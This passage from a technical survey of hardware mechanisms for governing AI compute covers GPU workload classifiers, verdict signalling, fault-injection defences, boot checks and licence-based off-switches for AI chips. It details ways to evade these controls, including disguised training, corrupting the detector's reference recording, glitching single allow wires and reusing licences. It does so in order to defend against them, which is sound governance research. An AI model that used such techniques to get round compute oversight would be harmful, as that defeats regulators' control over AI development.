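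The classifier did worse on disguises missing from its training examples. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one kind of disguise and tested the classifier on it, detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest group, which they had designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The results also depend on the readings being genuine. A chip's owner who controls the software could forge them, so the hardware would have to protect and sign them.

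An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and measured the current. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. It detected the hardest disguise only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Detection rose to at least 98% after they added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when training updates a model's weights. They tested a single GPU.

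The detector in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, rather than learning to recognize prohibited work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes in a day of recordings, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is impressive for one GPU running one small model, but at the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

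This method is most vulnerable while the verifier is recording declared work. If the verifier forgets to record a permitted activity, somebody will notice because the detector keeps raising alarms. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the detector to miss later training without any sign of trouble. Testing the detector on known training exposes some of these failures but not all, so the verifier needs to control what runs during the recording.

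None of these methods can approve a kernel before it starts, since each needs seconds of activity. This hardly matters for a cap on training, because training runs last weeks. A gate could let the work begin and stop it once the evidence is strong enough.

### Rare violations and false blocks

When violations are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly permitted requests. If ten of a million requests are prohibited, a governance unit that detects 99% of prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of permitted ones will block about 10 prohibited requests and about 1,000 permitted ones.

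| | Prohibited requests | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9.9 | About 1,000 |
| Allowed | 0.1 | About 998,990 |

Only about 1% of the blocks are correct (9.9 ÷ 1,009.9). For half of them to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. At Rahman and Tajdari's measured rates, the unit would block about 30,600 permitted requests to catch the same ten. The comparison is rough because their rates apply to windows of activity rather than separate requests. Still, it suggests that current classifiers are far from accurate enough to block work on their own.

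Combining evidence from several windows helps reduce false positives. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring three flagged windows out of five would cut a false-positive rate of 3.06% to about 0.03%. In practice, a permitted job that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in the next, so the gain would be smaller.

Exact rules can also clear most requests before the classifier runs. Suppose signatures and approved-program lists correctly clear 990,000 of the million requests, and all ten prohibited ones are among the 10,000 that remain. The same classifier then blocks the ten prohibited requests and wrongly blocks about ten permitted ones.

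### Fixed logic, updatable rules or a learned classifier

Fixed logic is best for rules with exact answers, since it is the easiest to analyse and has no update mechanism to attack. But a numerical limit that nobody can change goes out of date. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. If that continued for five years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would permit models as capable as ones that take about 243 (3⁵) times that much computation to train today.

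Updatable rules can keep up with such changes and correct mistakes. The stakeholder approval that Petrie and Aarne require could be signatures from, for example, five of seven named parties. Adjusting a limit within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole program. O'Gara and colleagues also want mechanisms that can adapt to different chips and cluster layouts, which favours rules in software.

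A learned classifier can recognise types of work that nobody knows how to define exactly, and its threshold is easy to adjust. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers. But nobody can analyse such a classifier as completely as a small circuit, and a new way of disguising the work may defeat it. It seems better suited to choosing which jobs an inspector should examine than to controlling a gate directly. The gate can rely on signatures and operation counts, with limits that the parties can update.

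### Judging purpose

Purpose is easier to judge from what people ask a model to do than from the chip's arithmetic. A company that serves a model to customers has the text of their requests and knows which account sent each one. *Beyond Training* mainly covers 20 mechanisms that work while a model is serving customers, such as filters on its output, limits on how much each customer can use, and permission checks on an AI agent's actions. Ansari finds that 15 of them build on technology that major providers already use.

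How well the mechanisms hold up depends on the adversary. Ansari rated each one against adversaries in different roles, including users and deployers (those who run the model for others), at three levels of capability, the highest being that of a state.

| Adversary's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
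| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level deployer and three as partly effective: proof from secure hardware of which model is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and usage limits. Most of the 17 fail because such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, outside the platform that applies the controls. Ansari based these judgements on published work and company documents, not on attacks on real systems.

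Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but a separate filter or account limit still works unless that person also controls the platform. A hardware gate would also sit outside the model, and it could remain in place on a deployer's own machines. The governance unit would still have trouble judging a computation's purpose there, because the deployer would control the account records and could choose which requests to disclose.

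## How the verdict is sent back and tied to one request

A correct decision fails if it is garbled on its way to the gate or if the gate applies it to the wrong kernel. Along with "allow" or "block", the verdict therefore has to include information that lets the gate detect corruption and identify the kernel the verdict applies to.

| Field in the verdict | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
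| Identity of the request | An allow meant for one request releases another |
| Digest (a hash) of exactly what the governance unit checked | A program gets one kernel approved and runs a different one under the same request number |
| Decision | The gate can tell that a check has finished, but not how it ended |
| Freshness value | Someone records an allow and sends it again later |
| Authentication | Anyone with access to the link can forge an allow |

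The decision field has to separate "finished" from "passed". OpenTitan, the open-source security processor that Parisi and colleagues used, checks its read-only memory (ROM), which holds the first code the chip runs, before it starts the main processor. According to OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces*, the checking circuit sends a "done" signal and a "good" signal, and "good" is valid only when "done" is true. A gate that released work on "done" alone would also release work that had failed the check.

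A request number identifies a request and also shows that its verdict is fresh, but only until the number repeats. A host that submits 10-microsecond kernels back to back makes 100,000 requests a second. At that rate, a 32-bit request number would repeat after about 12 hours, and a recorded allow for the old request 7 would then match the new request 7. A 64-bit number would last almost six million years, provided it doesn't restart from zero when the power goes off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives two ways to avoid reuse after a reset for chip licences: a counter in memory that survives a power cut, or a nonce, a number used only once, which the chip draws at random. A gate could use either for its verdicts.

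How the verdict is authenticated depends on its route. If it travels over a few private wires inside the protected part of the chip, the wiring may be enough. If it crosses a shared bus or a network, the governance unit has to sign it or add a code that only a holder of a secret key can compute. The signature or code must cover all the fields together, because otherwise an attacker could combine the decision from one verdict with the identity in another. Petrie treats everything outside the checking circuit as untrusted, so an ordinary management core can carry the messages without becoming part of the gate.

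### From request to release

These fields add some bookkeeping to the gate's basic cycle of idle, pending, and released or blocked:

1. When a kernel arrives, the gate stores its own copy, assigns a request number and a nonce, computes the digest, and enters all three in a table of pending checks.
2. The governance unit returns a verdict with the five fields.
3. The gate checks the authentication, then looks for a pending entry with the same number, nonce and digest. If it finds none, it ignores the verdict.
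4. The gate deletes the entry. If the verdict is allow, it turns on the start signal for that one kernel, then turns it off again.

Deleting the entry makes the verdict usable only once. The entry must be deleted no later than the release, or a second copy of the verdict could arrive in between and start the kernel a second time.

The governance unit may take longer over some requests than others, so verdicts can arrive in a different order from the requests. Suppose the host submits request 12, a large job that the rules permit, and then request 13, a small one that they forbid. The unit decides request 13 first. The table compares a gate that matches each verdict to its request by identity with a simpler one that applies each verdict to the oldest request still waiting.

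| Event | Gate that matches identities | Gate that assumes the order |
|---|---|---|
| Requests 12 and 13 arrive | Holds both | Holds both |
| Block for 13 arrives | Discards 13 | Discards 12 |
| Allow for 12 arrives | Starts 12 | Starts 13, which the rules forbid |
| A second copy of the allow for 12 arrives | Finds no entry and ignores it | May apply it to the next request |

The simpler gate makes two mistakes even though both verdicts were correct and arrived intact. But matching identities doesn't determine when an approved kernel should start. If request 13 had been allowed but needed the result of request 12, the gate would have to hold the approved kernel until request 12 finished.

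The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes a software version of this exchange. The operating system pauses a program's system call and notifies a second program, the supervisor, which decides what should happen. Each notification contains a unique number that the supervisor must include in its reply. A second reply to the same notification fails, as does a reply sent after the first program has ended or abandoned the call. A hardware gate likewise needs to reject a verdict on a request that the host has cancelled, so that a late allow doesn't start a kernel that nobody is waiting for.

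A verdict that matches no pending request may also be a sign of attack. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* advise designers to monitor the reply line at all times, even when no request is pending, and to treat a stray pulse as a possible fault. In OpenTitan's ROM check, a "done" signal at an unexpected moment puts the checking circuit into an invalid state. The circuit then raises an alert and doesn't signal the rest of the chip to continue starting up.

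### Changes between the check and the release

Suppose a kernel's job size is stored in memory that other cores can write to. The governance unit reads a size of 1,000 rows and approves the job. While the verdict is on its way, another core changes the size to 1,000,000, and the gate starts the larger job. The request number and nonce still match because the verdict message is intact. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

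Linux's mechanism has this weakness because an attacker can rewrite the paused call's arguments after the supervisor has inspected them but before the call continues. The Linux manual therefore warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Letting a call continue is safe only if another mechanism would stop the dangerous version anyway.

Besides copying the request or locking its memory, a hardware gate can hash the request again at release.

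Copying works well for small items. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing a kernel takes about 1 KB, so copying the description would probably take few resources. The governance unit has to check the same copy that the gate later uses to start the kernel. But a description normally contains addresses, and copying an address doesn't protect the data stored there. If the verdict depends on that data, the gate has to copy it too.

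The Linux supervisor can do something similar by carrying out the call itself with the values it has already read. This can still fail if the first program abandons the call and reuses the memory just before the supervisor reads it, because the supervisor would then act on meaningless bytes. To prevent this, the supervisor has to confirm after each read, and before using what it read, that the call is still waiting.

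Locking is better for data too large to copy, such as a model's weights. The lock has to start before the check and cover every component that can write to the memory, so it raises the same wiring problem as the gate.

With re-hashing, the gate computes the digest again just before release and compares it with the one in the verdict. This catches any change made up to that point, but not one made while the kernel is running. It is also slow for large data. An H100 would need at least 33 milliseconds just to read 100 gigabytes of weights at 3 terabytes per second, long enough to run more than 3,000 kernels of 10 microseconds each. It is probably best to lock the weights, hash them once, and keep them locked for as many kernels as possible.

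Arm uses a different approach in its system memory management unit (SMMU), a circuit that checks which memory addresses a device such as a GPU or DMA engine may use. When an access fails the check, the SMMU can stall it and alert software. The software may change the permissions and then tell the SMMU to retry or terminate the access. A retry repeats the check, so if the software orders one by mistake, the access fails again instead of going through.

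Caches can reopen the gap, because some devices keep addresses that the SMMU has already translated and approved, and a setting determines whether later accesses to those addresses skip further checks. According to *Chapter 4 Commands*, part of the SMMU's specification, software that withdraws a permission then has to change the permission table, clear the SMMU's cached copy, wait for that to finish, clear the device's copy, and wait again. Until the last step is complete, the device may still be using the old permission. A governance gate that caches verdicts would need a similar procedure. If the change had to take effect immediately, the gate would also have to hold new kernels until the procedure finished.

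### Why a single "allow" wire is fragile

A careless design may reduce the result of even elaborate checks to one wire, where 1 means allow and 0 means block. If a fault changes that 0 to a 1, the kernel starts, so an attacker who can cause the fault does not need to break the signature or guess the nonce. OpenTitan makes this point about designs that feed several checks into a cryptographic calculation but end with a comparison that produces a single bit. The extra checks are then "only marginally helpful", because the attacker can target that bit.

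OpenTitan encodes important yes-or-no values across several wires. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* lists the four-bit value for true as 0110 and the value for false as 1001. All four bits differ, and the other 14 combinations are invalid. The eight-bit codes, 10010110 and 01101001, also differ in every bit. The OpenTitan code that Open Secura hosts includes a test for invalid values and a strict test for "enabled". A gate should test its verdicts strictly, so that only the exact code for allow can start a kernel.

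Suppose each bit flips by accident with probability 0.001, which is far too high for a real wire but makes the arithmetic easy. A single-wire block turns into an allow once in a thousand verdicts. With the four-bit code, all four bits have to flip:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻¹²

If each bit independently has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the chance that all four flip and turn a block into an allow is 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion. But permitted work fails more often than with a single wire, because any flip spoils an allow. The chance that at least one of four bits flips is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for one wire. Almost all of these errors produce an invalid code, so the gate can detect them and request the verdict again.

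The gate's own state needs the same protection. If two bits encode the four states idle, pending, released and blocked, a single flip can turn at least one of the other states into released. OpenTitan's designers often use longer codes in which any two states differ in at least three bits. Five bits are enough for the gate:

| State | Code |
|---|---|
| Idle | 00110 |
| Pending | 01101 |
| Released | 10011 |
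| Blocked | 11000 |

Any one or two flips turn a valid code into one of the 28 invalid ones. Going from pending to released takes four.

By comparison, the SMMU's reply to a device's request for a page of memory uses 10 for success, 00 and 01 for two kinds of failure, and treats 11 as illegal. Flipping one bit changes 00, a failure, into 10, success. This encoding is reasonable for a message that only reports whether the page is available, but it would be a poor one for a governance verdict.

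### Deliberate faults

The figure of one in a trillion assumes that the bits fail independently, which may be nearly true of accidental faults but is not true of deliberate ones. Fault injection attacks disturb a running chip, for example through its power supply or with a laser, to try to make it skip a check or store a wrong value. One disturbance can affect several neighbouring wires at once, and the attacker can choose when it happens.

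If one disturbance in a million changed all four bits in the right way, the failure rate would be about one in a million, and the calculation for independent flips would not apply. An attacker who made a million attempts at those odds would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The gate should therefore count invalid codes and stop accepting requests after a few of them.

The choice of code still helps. OpenTitan assumes that an attacker can most easily force a group of bits to all zeros or all ones. Both are invalid in the four-bit code, and changing 1001 to 0110 requires changing two bits from 0 to 1 and the other two from 1 to 0.

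Four wires give little protection if they all copy one earlier bit, because a fault in that bit changes all of them. Open Secura's *[rom_ctrl] Make the mux select into a MuBi4* describes a change that removed such a weak point from OpenTitan's ROM controller. The designers made the four-bit value part of the circuit's state code, so the bits go straight to the switch they control, without a "glitchable 1-bit intermediate". For OpenTitan's encryption unit, Vogel, in *[aes] Switch to multi-rail main controller FSM*, describes separate copies of the control logic, each driving only one bit of the important signals.

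The software that turns a design into a circuit can undo this work by merging duplicated logic to save space. Vogel's change prevents this by putting special buffers between the copies. lowRISC, which works on OpenTitan, also uses simulation and verification tools to look for vulnerabilities to faults before a chip goes into production.

Designers can add several other defences:

- The circuit can run a sensitive calculation twice and compare the results.
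- Random delays make it harder to time a disturbance.
- Sensors can detect unusual voltages or light, although a sensor that is too sensitive will stop legitimate work.
- The logic that produces an allow can be arranged so that a disturbance is likely to spoil the result, while a block sits in a simple stored form that recovers on the next clock tick.

Petrie proposes the most extreme form of redundancy: thousands of separate checking circuits on each chip. An attacker would have to make most of them fail without damaging the calculations they control, and random timing would prevent one disturbance from disrupting them all at once. This is a good defence against faults in individual circuits, but it wouldn't help if every circuit accepted the same forged verdict, so Petrie also suggests mixing different designs on one chip.

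The verdict can also be something the computation needs in order to run, such as a key. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the ROM controller describes a circuit that sends the digest of the ROM's contents to the part of the chip that derives the root key. If an attacker alters the ROM and forces the "good" signal to true, the chip starts but has the wrong key and can no longer prove its identity. A governance gate could similarly keep each kernel encrypted and have the allow verdict supply the key. An attacker who only forced the allow signal would then start the processor on meaningless data. The key would need to be different for every request, or one allow verdict would unlock later copies of the same kernel.

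### Paired wires for alarms

An alarm must sound by default so that damage to its signal never silences it, whereas damage to the allow signal must never start a kernel.

OpenTitan sends each alert over a pair of wires that normally carry opposite values. If both carry the same value for longer than a slight timing difference can explain, the receiver reports an error, according to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the alert handler. A second pair carries the acknowledgement, and a third carries test signals at random intervals, each of which the sender has to answer. The tests let the receiver distinguish a sender that an attacker has disabled from one with nothing to report.

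The lines that trigger emergency actions follow a stricter rule. If a pair of these lines carries an invalid value, the receiving circuit performs the action, because it might not be able to report the problem. In a governance gate, interference with the line that triggers a halt should therefore cause a halt.

### What a block does

A block verdict stops the requested operation, but designers have to decide what happens to everything else.

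| Form of block | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse once | The gate discards one request, and other work continues | The program can keep trying |
| Trap to software | The processor jumps to a program that decides what to do | That program becomes part of the gate |
| Roll back | The host returns to an earlier permitted state | It needs saved state and can't undo every outside effect |
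| Reset | The chip restarts from a known state | Every job on the chip loses its progress |
| Lock until a person intervenes | Nothing runs | Anyone who can trigger the lock can disable the chip |

A refusal should normally come with an error message. But Arm's SMMU can be set to ignore a forbidden access silently, so that reads return zero and writes have no effect, and Linux's supervisor can report success for a call that never ran. If an AI accelerator blocked a legitimate computation by mistake, a silent refusal would be much worse than an error, because it could replace part of a model's weights with zeros and let a training run continue for days before anyone noticed.

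A trap is more flexible, since software can report the reason for the refusal, correct the request or end the program. But if the chip's owner controls that software, the software must not be able to turn a block into an allow. It can submit a new request, which goes through the gate like any other.

OpenTitan's encryption unit locks when its control circuit enters an invalid state. Vogel, in *[aes] Use sparse encodings for FSMs, trigger alert for invalid states*, explains that the unit then can't finish its current operation or start another until it is reset. This is a sound response to a fault, but it wouldn't stop a chip's owner, who can reset the unit by switching the power off and on. A governance lock meant to last until a person intervenes would have to be stored in memory that survives a power cut and released by an authenticated message.

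The forms can also follow one another. OpenTitan's alert handler first sends an interrupt so that software can deal with the problem. If too many alerts accumulate, or software doesn't respond in time, the handler goes through up to four further stages, which might lower the processor's privileges, erase secrets and finally reset the chip. In one example from its documentation, the sixteenth alert starts the sequence, and the stages last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 clock cycles, or about 1.1 milliseconds in total at 1 GHz. Software can stop the sequence by clearing a counter unless the designer has locked that control, and a governance gate would need it locked.

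A gate should respond differently to a valid block verdict and to an invalid signal. A block verdict usually means that somebody submitted work the rules don't permit, perhaps by mistake, so refusing the work and returning an error is enough. An invalid signal suggests a fault or an attack, and repeated cases justify a reset or a lock. Locking on the first invalid signal would be too harsh, because at the flip rate of 0.001 used above, a gate with a four-bit verdict would lock after about 250 verdicts on average. With 10-microsecond kernels, that would take about 2.5 milliseconds.

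## Start-up checks and licences that expire

A gate can check a machine once, when it starts, or grant permission for a limited amount of work and halt the chip when the permission runs out. These coarser gates avoid most of the delay of checking every instruction or kernel, and start-up checks are already common in servers.

### Holding a server in reset

When an ordinary server powers on, a small management controller sets up the hardware and releases the main processor from reset. The processor loads its first firmware from a flash memory chip, and that firmware starts loading the operating system. Malicious code in the flash chip therefore runs before any security software, and it remains even if the owner replaces the hard drive.

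Google's Titan security chip sits between the flash chip and the rest of the machine. Frazelle, in *Securing the Boot Process*, describes the order of events:

1. Titan holds the machine in reset.
2. It runs code from its own read-only memory and tests its memory for tampering.
3. It verifies and loads its own firmware.
4. It verifies the server's boot firmware.
5. It signals that the rest of the machine may leave reset, and the main processor starts.

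The main processor can't run any instructions until the check is complete, so no earlier software can interfere. AMD's Platform Secure Boot does something similar inside the processor package. According to Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust*, it authenticates the first block of firmware before releasing the main cores from reset.

Intel's version, Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR), runs on a separate reprogrammable chip. It became an option on servers with third-generation Xeon processors, and Intel (2021) published its code. PFR verifies firmware images before any firmware code runs and filters traffic on the system's buses. If an image fails the check, PFR can restore a protected, known-good copy. Without this recovery step, a corrupted image could leave a server unusable until somebody repaired it by hand, which Intel warns could take days or weeks for a whole data centre. Intel (2026) still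 lists PFR among its security features.

Microsoft says its Cerberus chip also sits on the path to the flash memory, where it intercepts the host's accesses to firmware. The chip compares the firmware with a list of authorised versions and sends its measurements to a separate service. That service decides whether the server may join Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and run customers' work, according to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*. A server that fails this second check stays out of Azure, but the check doesn't stop its processor.

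Intel and Microsoft refer to guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. Under the draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), manufacturers should protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect corruption, and restore a good version. The draft covers graphics processors and network controllers as well as the main processor. NIST released the final version in May 2018.

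### What these gates stop, and who can open them

NVIDIA's accelerators also have a start-up check. In the H100, a separate device authenticates the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU boot from it, according to the product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024).

In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, the GPU accepts no computing work until an administrator inside the customer's virtual machine sets its "ready state". This gives the customer time to check a signed report on the GPU's identity and firmware before sending it any secrets.

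| Gate | What it holds back | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | The whole machine | Whoever can sign firmware that Titan accepts |
| Intel PFR | All of the platform's firmware code | Whoever can supply images that pass its check |
| Cerberus with Azure's attestation service | The server's entry into Azure | Microsoft |
| H100 firmware check | The GPU's start-up | NVIDIA, which signs the firmware |
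| NVIDIA's ready state | Computing work on the GPU | The customer's own administrator |

The mechanism in the last row is the closest to a gate on AI computation, since it stops work rather than firmware. It protects customers from a cloud provider or a tampered GPU, but a regulator could not rely on it to restrain customers because they can open the gate themselves.

The other checks mostly protect the owner as well. In the Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust*, the system's owner sets the policy on whose signatures are accepted. This helps a company defend its servers, but it cannot enforce a rule the company might want to break.

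Intel's Boot Guard, an older feature that checks the processor's firmware, takes the choice of firmware away from the owner. The manufacturer burns its public key into the chip, after which nobody can turn the check off, and only Intel or the manufacturer can sign new firmware. Frazelle objects that people have a right to choose the firmware on hardware they own. A governance gate would need to deny owners that choice. A permanent check can also be faulty. In 2018 Trammell Hudson described a flaw in Boot Guard that let unsigned firmware boot normally.

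Even a perfect start-up check has a narrow scope. A permitted training run and a prohibited one can use identical firmware, so the check passes both. A server that runs for a year without restarting is checked only once in that time. A valid signature shows who approved the firmware but not whether it is free of mistakes, so the Open Compute Project requires a way to revoke firmware after signing.

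The start-up check can guarantee that a particular piece of firmware is running. If that firmware contains a licence check, the owner can't simply replace it with firmware that lacks one.

### A licence in firmware

Petrie's 2024 proposal uses this to add an expiry date of sorts to existing chips. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number, and permits a certain number of clock cycles. A regulator signs it. The firmware then works as follows:

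1. After the start-up check, it looks for an unused licence for this chip, with a valid signature and a higher number than any licence used before.
2. If there is none, it reports an error and blocks all computation.
3. If there is one, it records the licence number and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

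Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles. At 2 GHz, it lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

Clock cycles are a crude measure, because idle cycles count the same as busy ones. But every AI chip can count them, and the firmware doesn't need to analyse the workload because it only has to enable or disable the chip. Petrie thinks this makes the change simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

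The regulator can still consider the workload when it decides whether to renew a licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing new licences only if auditors have received evidence that earlier work followed the rules. A failed audit could then at least stop the next week's work.

A licence check in firmware has several weak points. The owner might install an older release that lacks the check, so the chip needs rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up. If the manufacturer signs a flawed release, any chip whose minimum still permits that release can use it indefinitely. The manufacturer's signing key is also as powerful as the regulator's, because its holder can approve firmware with no licence check. Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-timed voltage disturbance can make the start-up check accept unsigned firmware on chips that lack protection against it.

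Preventing reuse is the most awkward problem. The chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used, and an owner who can rewrite that record can use one licence forever. Signing the record doesn't help much, because the owner could restore an older, validly signed copy. Petrie's safer option is to record used licences in fuses, tiny components that the chip can change once, permanently. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare.

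That shortage favours longer licences. If each licence uses one fuse, 5.8-day licences need about 315 fuses over five years. With 100 fuses, each licence has to last at least 18 days, and with 20, about three months. Restarts use up fuses faster, because the unused part of a licence is lost when the power goes off and the next start needs another fuse.

Chips without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a request containing random data each time they start, and wait for a signed reply. Petrie treated this as the fallback in 2024, but it became the main idea of the 2025 design.

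Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. The estimate depended on manufacturers' help and on chip details they don't publish. Ansari's April 2026 survey still rated hardware-enforced licensing as needing research.

### The embedded off-switch

The 2025 design by Petrie puts the licence check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a circuit that performs additions or a switch that sends data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

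A block goes through the following cycle:

1. At power-on, its allowance is zero, so the logic it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it increases its allowance by a set amount.
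5. Every operation of the controlled logic reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts that logic again.

Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, after the controls that stop a train if the driver lets go. To halt a chip, the authoriser only has to stop sending licences. This works even if the chip is in an unknown building with no internet connection, where nobody could reliably send it an "off" signal.

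The slow step, checking a signature, happens only at renewal. Between renewals, each operation needs only a quick counter check, so the design should add much less delay than a gate that waits for a decision on every kernel. The drawback is that the blocks have no information about the kernels. Petrie mentions licences for particular models or approved workloads as future work.

The signature circuit takes up most of each block. A compact one needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

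(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The gate takes up little area when measured in transistors, but this measure leaves out the wires that carry nonces and licences to 10,000 places. Petrie accepts that the blocks could complicate the physical design. The paper doesn't describe a simulated or built chip, so the gate's actual overhead is unknown.

Renewals may also produce more traffic than Petrie suggests. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks produce 160 kilobytes per renewal. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes would cover only about 600 blocks. Either amount is tiny for a network, but the owner of an isolated data centre may worry about letting out any random-looking data, since it could conceal secrets.

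The authoriser has more to do. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block renewed its licence twice a day, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. One signature could cover a batch of nonces, but each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that its nonce was in the batch.

### Could a nonce repeat?

If a block happened to generate a nonce that the authoriser had already approved, an old licence would work again. Petrie estimates the chance from the number of licences issued over five years. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day:

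10⁴ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 ≈ 36 × 10¹² licences

A 128-bit nonce has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is therefore

(36 × 10¹²) ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 10⁻²⁵

Petrie's footnote lists 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give 3.6 × 10¹² licences, but the stated total is right for 10,000 blocks. An owner who collected every licence ever issued and drew a trillion new nonces would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding a match, and a match would renew a single block once.

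This assumes that the nonces are random. If interference reduced a generator to 40 unpredictable bits, it would have about a trillion possible outputs, fewer than the number of licences issued. Old licences would then often match new nonces. Petrie proposes combining several random sources so that an attacker has to bias all of them, and adding some blocks that don't use random numbers.

### How redundancy changes the odds

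An attacker usually needs to find only one flaw. With thousands of blocks, though, the attacker has to get past most of them, because bypassing one frees only a single adder or switch.

Failed attempts are not the main obstacle, because an attacker can often try again. Damage is harder to recover from. Suppose an attacker physically alters 5,000 blocks, and each alteration has a 0.1% chance of ruining something essential. The chance that the chip survives is

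0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

For the chip to have an even chance of surviving, the risk per alteration would have to be below about 1 in 7,200. Petrie therefore places the security transistors right next to the logic they protect, and notes that features on advanced chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve.

The main adversary in the paper is a secret, billion-dollar non-state project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which would require 50 million alterations. One machine making a perfect alteration every minute would take 95 years, and a hundred machines would take about one year. Having many blocks therefore makes the attack slower and more expensive, but physical protection such as a secure enclosure still matters. Petrie also considers a state that attacks openly and may have helped manufacture the chips. Extra blocks don't help if someone weakened all of them at the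 factory, so Petrie wants auditors to check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

Petrie's argument about damage relies on a weak assumption, that breaking any local part of an AI chip will make the overall computation faulty. Manufacturers routinely sell large chips with faulty sections switched off. If each block controlled only its own small section, an attacker could unlock some sections and abandon the others. To prevent this, the blocks would have to control parts that the whole chip shares, such as the routes between sections and memory. Petrie does call for an audit of the layout to ensure that several blocks control every path for computation and data.

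Redundancy also does not protect against a stolen authorisation key, which would open every block at once. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys. Using different keys matters a lot because the matching public keys are wired into the chip. This stops anyone from substituting a false key, but it also prevents anyone from replacing a real one after a theft. The keys need backups too, because the chips would never run again if someone destroyed every copy.

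| | Firmware licence (2024) | Embedded off-switch (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the licence | The chip's firmware | Thousands of separate circuits |
| What runs down | Clock cycles | Operations in each block |
| What prevents reuse | A record of used licences | A new nonce for each licence |
| Where the authoriser's public key is | In firmware, so an update can change it | In the wiring, permanently |
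| Can chips already sold have it? | Possibly, through an update | No |
| Who could remove it | Whoever holds the manufacturer's firmware key | Only someone who can alter the hardware |

The firmware version is worth having because it can be deployed quickly, particularly against ordinary theft and smuggling, but it would be unlikely to stop a state. Petrie presents it as a first step, with licences in the same format that better hardware would use, so that the approval process could carry over.

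### Blocks that make different assumptions

Petrie sketches three other kinds of block that could be mixed with the main one on the same chip.

The first design has no random number generator. Each block makes a nonce by combining its own identity with a counter, which it raises by changing one antifuse, a memory bit that can change only once. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 antifuses, so 2,000 are enough. Changing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might cut off to stop the counter. The block should therefore confirm that the counter has gone up before it adds to the allowance.

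Another variant replaces public-key signatures, some of which a future quantum computer could forge, with a secret 256-bit key that the block shares with the authoriser. An attacker could try to extract this key from the chip, so every block needs a different one. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to guard 320 gigabytes of keys. Petrie says the encryption circuit would take up 20 square micrometres in an older manufacturing process. That figure must be a mistake, because only a few dozen logic gates would fit in that area, but the blocks may well be small anyway.

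The last variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 that the licence must contain. Every licence reveals up to 50 bits to anyone watching, so these blocks would renew their licences only monthly. After 100 licences, an observer might know half the bits. A forger would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, taking up to 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts. If the block needs a second to check each one, trying them all takes about a year.

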